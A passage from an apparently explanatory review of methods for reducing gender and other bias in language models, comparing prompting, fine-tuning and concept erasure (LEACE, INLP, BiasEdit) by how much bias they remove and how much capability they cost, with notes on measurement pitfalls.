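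Prompts usually reduced bias more than training did in this comparison, and they leave the weights unchanged. But Karvonen and Marks found that prompts that worked in simple tests failed when the tests included realistic details, so these results may not carry over to real use.

In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) fine-tuned models towards either an even split of women and men in each profession or the actual split in US labour statistics. They measured bias as the divergence between the model's split and the target, and averaged the results over five training runs. The last two columns give the rise in masked-word loss for the BERT models and in perplexity for the Llama models.

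| Model | Target | Reduction in bias | Rise on GAP | Rise on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Even split | 99.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| BERT-base | Even split | 99.5% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| BERT-large | Even split | 99.4% | 14.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Actual shares | 53.8% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Actual shares | 56.7% | 4.2% | 1.3% |

For every model, the rise was larger on GAP, a collection of passages with ambiguous pronouns, than on general Wikipedia text. This is what one would expect if changing gender associations mainly harms predictions of gendered words. This result doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable, because the method doesn't require the vectors to hide gender.

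The researchers also showed that, for BERT-large, some of the increase in loss was not needed to reduce bias. With actual shares as the target, their main method raised the loss on GAP by 56%. Adding an objective that preserves ordinary word prediction cut that rise to 28% and increased the reduction in bias from 60% to 65%.

### Bias that nobody targeted

Debiasing one attribute can make another bias worse, even if the edit works as intended. Suppose a fixed model scores people by a − b, where a is 1 for men and −1 for women, and b is 1 or −1 depending on race. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5 and each value is equally common, the average scores of the two racial groups differ by 1, because the gender term partly cancels the race term. Setting a to zero removes the gender term and doubles the racial gap to 2.

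Measurements of such effects are mixed. In BiasFreeBench, Xu and colleagues trained models to reduce one type of bias and tested them on nine. DPO worked about as well with gender data alone as with all the data, while supervised fine-tuning generalised best with all the data. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, almost every version of both methods made bias worse.

Islam and colleagues tested their methods on 45 kinds of stereotype that they hadn't used in training. Both steering and removing heads lowered the stereotype ratings on all five models. A simpler method, asking a model to reconsider its answer, raised the ratings on all five, from a range of 0.35–0.51 to a range of 0.61–0.82.

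When Xu and colleagues replaced the key words in their BiasEdit test sentences with synonyms, debiasing made Mistral 7B's gender score worse. The score rose from 48.2%, close to the ideal of 50%, to 58.2%.

### Erasure or only different outputs

Interview rates, stereotype scores and ratings of answers all measure outputs. A model can do well on them even if the attribute is as easy to predict from its vectors as before. Researchers have to test the vectors themselves to show that the attribute has been erased, with probes or by comparing the groups' distributions.

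By that standard, only the part-of-speech experiment measures the cost of erasure, and only of linear erasure.

BiasEdit certainly leaves the attribute in most of the model. On Llama 3 8B, it changes weights only in the last two blocks of layers, so for any given text the vectors in all earlier blocks are unchanged.

Fine-tuning may have a similar effect. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the vectors at seven depths in 15 models. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the change increased towards the output. In GPT-2 Medium, 98% of the change was in the final layer. None of these runs was meant to reduce bias, but they suggest that a fine-tuned model can give different answers while its earlier layers remain almost the same.

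A small capability loss after such methods is good for people who only use the model's answers. But it isn't evidence that a company could publish the model's vectors without revealing the attribute, or that complete erasure would cause an equally small loss.

### Four sources of excess loss

An eraser may delete more directions than the attribute occupies, as INLP did when it erased part-of-speech information from BERT. When researchers edited one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so INLP, the cruder method, also led to a different conclusion about where the model uses grammar.

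To test whether a model loses capability because the attribute was erased, researchers can remove an equal number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, the loss comes from the number of directions removed and not from the attribute. But 17 random directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space, as many as LEACE removed, contain about 2% of the variance on average, while the directions that encode an attribute may contain much more. Removing random directions that contain the same share of the variance would be a fairer comparison.

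**Estimation error.** With too little data, the eraser removes the wrong direction. Suppose vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the eraser uses the difference between the averages of two groups of 128 texts. The random error in that difference has a typical length of

√(2 · 4,096 / 128) = 8

If the true difference also has a length of 8, the estimated direction is about 45 degrees off. Removing it leaves about 71% of the true difference and deletes something unrelated. With 12,800 texts per group, the error shrinks to 0.8 and only about 10% of the difference remains. Fitting the eraser on more and more data can check for this problem, because any loss that disappears as the data grows was due to estimation error.

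Later layers learned to process unedited vectors, and they may fail on edited ones that contain all the information they need. This explains why Gemma-3 broke when Karvonen and Marks chose zero instead of the midpoint. It probably also explains why LEACE made Pythia 6.9B worse than guessing by frequency.

Researchers can retrain the later layers on ordinary text with the edit in place, and give the unedited model the same extra training for comparison. If the edited model then performs as well as the unedited one, its vectors still contained the necessary information. They should also measure the bias again after retraining, because retraining can bring it back, as it did for the profession classifier trained on LEACE's vectors.

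A single benchmark can miss serious damage to a model. AttenD, an earlier debiasing method, maintained its scores on a set of language tasks called GLUE in its original paper. When Shrestha and Srinivasan retrained it, AttenD removed almost all the bias from BERT-base, but the loss on masked words rose from 0.47 to 10.8. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would produce a lower loss, about 10.3. GLUE may have missed this damage because researchers usually fine-tune BERT again for each GLUE task, which lets the model recover.

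A small change in a test score can also be due to chance. The COPA scores in BiasFreeBench change in whole points, which suggests the test has 100 questions. The 3-point gain under Safe RLHF would then be a net gain of three correct answers. Even if no answer changed from right to wrong, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The 34-point loss from the task vector is far too large to be chance.

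A sound check uses several tests, including plain text prediction, and reports error bars for variation across both questions and repeated training runs. The same edit lowered MMLU scores by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 but by up to 3.7% for a Gemma-3 model. Because results vary this much between models, and the capability scores above come only from open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, they are a weak basis for predicting the loss in the leading models of 2026.
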